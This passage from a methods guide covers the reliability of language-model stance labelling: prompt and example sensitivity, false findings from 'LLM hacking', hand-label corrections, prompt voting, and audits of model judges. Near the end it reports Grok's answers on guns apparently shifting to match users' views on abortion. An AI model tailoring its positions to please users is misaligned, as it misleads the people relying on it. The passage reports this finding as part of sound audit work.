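The subtractions remove the noise left in each average. A set's average covers all six orders, so its only noise is random variation between runs. An order's average also depends on which ten sets the researcher drew, so its correction uses the whole remaining variance. In this invented case, order has little effect of its own, but some sets work quite differently depending on their order.

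Labels can vary more between runs of the same prompt than people expect. In their 2026 study, Pietroń and colleagues ran each prompt three times with every model except GPT-5.2, at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the output. They measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Kappa was typically above 0.8 for models larger than Llama 8B, a level they call very good agreement, and lower for smaller models. But given the label shares of the nuclear energy sentences, a kappa of 0.8 means that two runs of the same prompt differ on about 11% of sentences.

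Repeating a single prompt gives only a rough estimate of this noise, because some prompts may produce less stable answers than others. If the budget allows more calls, repeating three or four prompts from different sets would give a better estimate.

The 200 test sentences are a sample too. If a quarter of them are labeled For, that share has a standard error of about 3 points as an estimate for the whole corpus. Running more prompts will not reduce this error. It hardly affects comparisons between prompts, though, because every prompt is used on the same sentences.

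### The same accuracy with opposite results

Changing the examples can reverse which side appears more common in a debate without changing the model's accuracy. In the invented results below, people labelled 50 of the 200 sentences For, 50 Against and 100 No argument. Each row shows how a model labelled one of these groups with each of two example sets.

| Human label | Set A: For | Set A: Against | Set A: No argument | Set B: For | Set B: Against | Set B: No argument |
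|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For (50) | 44 | 2 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 14 |
| Against (50) | 8 | 28 | 14 | 2 | 44 | 4 |
| No argument (100) | 16 | 4 | 80 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| All (200) | 68 | 34 | 98 | 34 | 68 | 98 |

With either set, the model is right on 152 sentences, or 76%, and macro-F1 is 0.74. Yet in the labels from set A, arguments for the policy outnumber arguments against it by two to one, and in those from set B the reverse is true. In the human labels, the two sides are equal in number.

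The problem shows up when each side is scored separately. With set A, the model finds 88% of the For sentences but 56% of the Against sentences, and with set B the percentages are reversed. A study should therefore report, for each side, how many sentences the model found and how many it wrongly assigned to that side.

Errors also differ in how much they shift the balance between the sides. Labeling an Against sentence as For shifts it by two, because one side loses a sentence and the other gains it, while labeling a No argument sentence as For shifts it by one. Pietroń and colleagues counted each of the six possible confusions separately and found that the wording with the longer targets, one of four they used, made models much more likely to label neutral sentences as arguments.

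A sample of 200 sentences can be too small to measure how well the model finds a rare label. In the UKP corpus, about one in eight sentences on the death penalty is labeled For, so a random 200 would contain about 25. If the model finds 60% of those, the estimate has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Halving that error would take about 800 random sentences.

Errors on one side also distort comparisons. Suppose that 30% of the sentences in one newspaper and 20% in another are For, and that the model makes errors at the same rates on both. The 10-point difference shrinks to 7.2 points with set A and 5.2 with set B. With 300 sentences from each newspaper, the difference would be about 2.8 standard errors in the human labels, but only 1.9 in the model's labels with set A and 1.7 with set B, both below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the model made more errors on one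 newspaper's style than on the other's, its labels could also show a difference that does not exist.

### Wrong conclusions in published research tasks

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, including two on stance, and set up 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task, for a total of 13 million model labels.

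A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels led to a different result from the human labels. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Its overall error rate was 31%, with the two kinds of case weighted equally. The smallest models reached 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

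The choice of model and prompt could nearly always change the result. Where the human labels showed no difference, 99.2% of hypotheses had at least one combination of model and prompt that gave the right answer, and 94.4% had at least one that gave a false finding, so at least 93.6% had both. Where there was a real difference, at least 94.3% of hypotheses could get either a right or a wrong answer. These figures include very weak models, but even among the seven best, 69.7% of hypotheses without a real difference had a combination that gave a false finding. A researcher could therefore support almost any claim by trying enough prompts and reporting only one.

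High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. In one task, some combinations had an F1 of 0.93 but led to wrong conclusions half the time. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

The study provides limited evidence about the effect of examples, because only 21 of its 199 prompts were few-shot and it never swapped one example set for another. Few-shot prompts led to slightly fewer wrong conclusions, but the choice between few-shot and zero-shot explained almost none of the variation. The researchers also dropped texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so texts from real debates may be harder to label. But the error rate fell with model size and ability, and none of the 18 models is current, so newer models may make fewer errors.

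Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 remedies that all use some hand labels. Using human labels where they existed and the model's labels elsewhere left false findings at 30% to 38%. Discarding the model's labels and analysing 100 hand-labelled texts reduced them to around 10%. Confidence-driven inference, which uses the hand labels to correct the model's errors, reduced them to the intended 5%.

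However, a method can produce few false findings and still miss many real differences. Random labels had a false-finding rate of only 8% but missed 93% of real differences. The corrected methods missed up to 60 percentage points more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. The lowest overall error rate, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels and no model. Choosing the model that performed best on the hand-labelled texts, instead of always using GPT-4o, improved results by about 4 points.

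### Correcting the share of For sentences

A correction is simpler when the goal is to estimate how many sentences take a side, not to compare groups. The researcher needs the model's labels for all the texts and human labels for a random sample of them. The sample shows how far the model's share is off, and the researcher subtracts that error from the full result:

$$\hat{s} = \bar{m}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{h}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{m}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

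Here $\bar{m}$ is the share the model labels For, and $\bar{h}$ is the share people label For. Suppose the full collection has 10,000 sentences and the 200 from the earlier example are a random sample of it.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share of For, all 10,000 sentences | 35.0% | 16.5% |
| Model's share of For, the 200 in the sample | 34.0% | 17.0% |
| Human share of For, the same 200 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
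| Corrected share | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| Standard error of the corrected share | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |

Before correction, the two example sets give estimates 18.5 points apart. Afterwards the gap is 1.5 points.

Most of the precision here comes from the hand labels. By themselves, they give an estimate of 25% with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the model's 10,000 labels add about as much precision as 65 to 80 more hand labels would. A more accurate model that confused For with the other two labels on only 5% of sentences, equally often in each direction, would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, the same as with 750 hand labels alone. This may help explain why human labels alone did so well in the comparison of remedies, where many of the models made a lot of errors.

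The method requires a random sample of the same texts, because errors on last year's debate may not match errors on this year's. The human labels must be correct and refer to the same target as the prompt. The sample must also be separate from the texts used to choose the prompt, because the chosen prompt probably makes fewer errors on those texts than on others, and the correction would then be too small.

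Sentences can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the researcher knows each chance and none is zero. For example, a researcher who wants more For sentences might hand-label 100 of the 3,500 that the model labeled For and 100 of the other 6,500. Each sampled sentence then represents 35 sentences in the first group or 65 in the second, and an error on it counts that many times. Design-based supervised learning, another remedy that Baumann and colleagues tested, uses known selection probabilities like these to correct regressions.

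The correction adjusts totals but does not change individual labels. Separate estimates for each newspaper or year require a hand-labelled sample from each one, large enough to measure the error there.

### Agreement between prompts

Researchers can measure how much their prompts agree without hand labels. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) treats prompts like human labellers and calculates how often each pair produces the same label (one minus the flip rate). The average over all pairs gives the overall agreement, and the standard deviation shows whether some prompts are outliers.

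For each task, the experiment used 20 prompts with the same meaning, half formal and half conversational. It varied the wording and not the examples, and neither task was stance classification. In one task, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B sorted 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% across the 20 wordings, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. Even at temperature 0, two wordings gave the same label only about 71% of the time with GPT-4o mini.

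The other task was to rate 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu concludes that labels are more stable when the model can rely on factual knowledge, but the evidence is mixed. Agreement looked very steady when near misses on the scale earned partial credit. When only identical labels counted, agreement between pairs of prompts ranged from 46% to 71%, and accuracy was about 30%. Agreement varied little across the pairs, but mostly because it was low for all of them.

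Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. One of the less accurate wordings in the question task still agreed with others up to 71% of the time. Similarly, 60 prompts might all wrongly label a neutral sentence about the death penalty as Against.

### Voting over several prompts

Voting, suggested earlier for the six orders of one example set, can also combine labels from prompts with different wordings. When GPT-4o mini did the question task, the voted labels from two groups of ten prompts matched 95% of the time, compared with 71% for the labels from two single prompts. Part of that increase comes from overlap, since groups of ten drawn from only 20 prompts usually share some prompts.

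Pietroń and colleagues tested voting across their four zero-shot prompt wordings on the UKP corpus. A simple majority vote, with ties broken at random, raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over the average single prompt. They also prompted the models for a certainty rating with each answer. Using the ratings only to break ties raised the gain to 4.5 points, but weighting every vote by them reduced it to 2.4. The ratings were often unreliable, and Llama 3B frequently gave a certainty of zero for answers that were better than guesses.

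| Model | Average of four prompts (%) | Vote with certainty as tie-breaker (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5 | 75.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.2 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0 | 80.4 |

With voting, gpt-oss-120b overtook GPT-5.2. Dropping one of the four wordings usually lowered the result slightly, and no set of three wordings was best for every model.

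Comparing the vote with an average wording makes these gains look a little better than they are. Some of the four wordings were clearly worse than others, and someone with a development set would use the best one. Voting also requires running four prompts instead of one. For Llama 3.3, the step-by-step prompt described earlier did slightly better than the vote.

The four prompts had different instructions and no examples, so the study does not show how well voting over example sets would work. The audit already includes 60 labels for every test sentence, so the researcher can test this without collecting more. The test is to take the labels from one prompt in each of five example sets, count the votes, and compare the result with the hand labels.

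Voting helps only with errors that the prompts do not share. Suppose three prompts each mislabel 48 of 200 sentences, an accuracy of 76%. If 30 of those errors are common to all three and the other 18 are different for each prompt, voting corrects the separate errors and raises accuracy to 85%. If all three prompts mislabel the same 48 sentences, accuracy stays at 76%, even if more prompts with the same errors are added.

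Voting can even exaggerate a leaning toward one label. Suppose each prompt has a 60% chance of labeling any of 100 neutral sentences Against, and otherwise labels it No argument. A single prompt will label about 60 of the sentences Against. A majority vote of nine independent prompts will label about 73 of them Against, because the majority usually falls on the more likely label. The vote makes the labels more stable but the estimate of opposition less accurate. Voting and hand correction therefore work best together, with the correction applied to the labels the vote produces.

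### Models that judge political stance

The same audit applies when the texts come from AI systems. Researchers increasingly use one model to score the political stance of another model's answers, and the score also depends on the judging model's prompt. The video judge described earlier accepted far too many answers when its example set was skewed, and a stance judge could make a similar error on one side of a dispute.

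Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gave six AI systems scripted conversations with users of different political identities. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then gave each answer that took a position a score from 0 to 10, using written scoring rules instead of labelled examples. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.923 across all topics, but only 0.400 on gun control.

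The cause was mostly one-word answers. The scripted user asked whether people should "just have free access to guns" and then pressed for a direct reply. Some systems answered only "Yes" or "No". On a scale from 0 for free access to 10 for a near-total ban, GPT-5.5 scored every bare "Yes" as 0 and nearly every bare "No" as 6, while Claude scored both as 5. The judges saw the answer without the conversation and had instructions to score only the position in that answer. Claude's score was defensible under a literal reading, but it erased the difference between supporting and opposing free access.

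One of the study's findings depends on which model scored the answers. Grok's answers on guns seemed to follow the user's views on abortion, even though the user had never mentioned guns. The effect was clear with GPT-5.5's scores but not statistically significant with Claude's. The raw answers favour GPT-5.5's scores. Among Grok's answers that took a position, 35% of those given to strongly anti-abortion users were just "Yes" to free access to guns, compared with none of those given to users who supported abortion rights.

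The wording of the rules also mattered. For another measure, Timoneda had the judges score earlier replies in the abortion conversations. In a small pilot, their scores correlated at −0.17. One rule told them to count disagreement with the user as a lean away from the user's side, but the scale measured support for legal abortion, and the judges resolved the conflict differently. After a revision, the correlation on another small sample was 0.73.

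A researcher auditing a stance judge would save 200 answers per topic and have people score them while seeing the question. The sample should include plenty of short answers and answers from both sides. If the judge's prompt contains examples, testing ten sets of examples in several orders would show how far the scores depend on them. At least one example should be a one-word reply. The results should list errors separately for each side, since a judge that scores only one side too mildly will make a system look more moderate than it is. An overall correlation can hide a failure on one topic, as it did here.

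The questions put to the system have to stay fixed during this audit. They also affect the measured stance, so if they changed along with the judge's examples, nobody could tell which change had affected the score. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared questions made by inserting a topic into a template with questions that a model wrote to resemble real users' requests. The model being tested appeared to have different political leanings depending on which kind it answered, most visibly when the questions were meant to be neutral.

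### What to publish

Readers can judge a set of stance labels only if they know which prompt produced them and how many others the researcher tried. A paper or its appendix should include:

- the full prompt, with every example sentence and its label in the order used
- the rule for choosing the examples, and who checked their labels
- the target, word for word, and the definition of each label
- the exact model version, the date and the settings, including temperature
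- the number of example sets, orders and repeated runs
- the average and spread of the main result over all of them
- errors for each side, and the number of invalid replies
- the size of any hand-labelled sample and how the researcher drew it.

Baumann and colleagues also recommend registering the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting every combination tested, which makes it harder to pick a convenient combination afterwards. Saving the model's replies matters because companies withdraw old models. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because conversations with the older version, which is no longer available, had been saved.

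The spread takes only a few lines to report. For the invented audit in this section, they might read:

Across ten example sets, each in six orders, the share of sentences labelled For averaged 26% and ranged from 14% to 38% (standard deviation 5.5 points). Repeated runs of one prompt had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. In a random sample of 200 sentences, two readers labelled 25% For.
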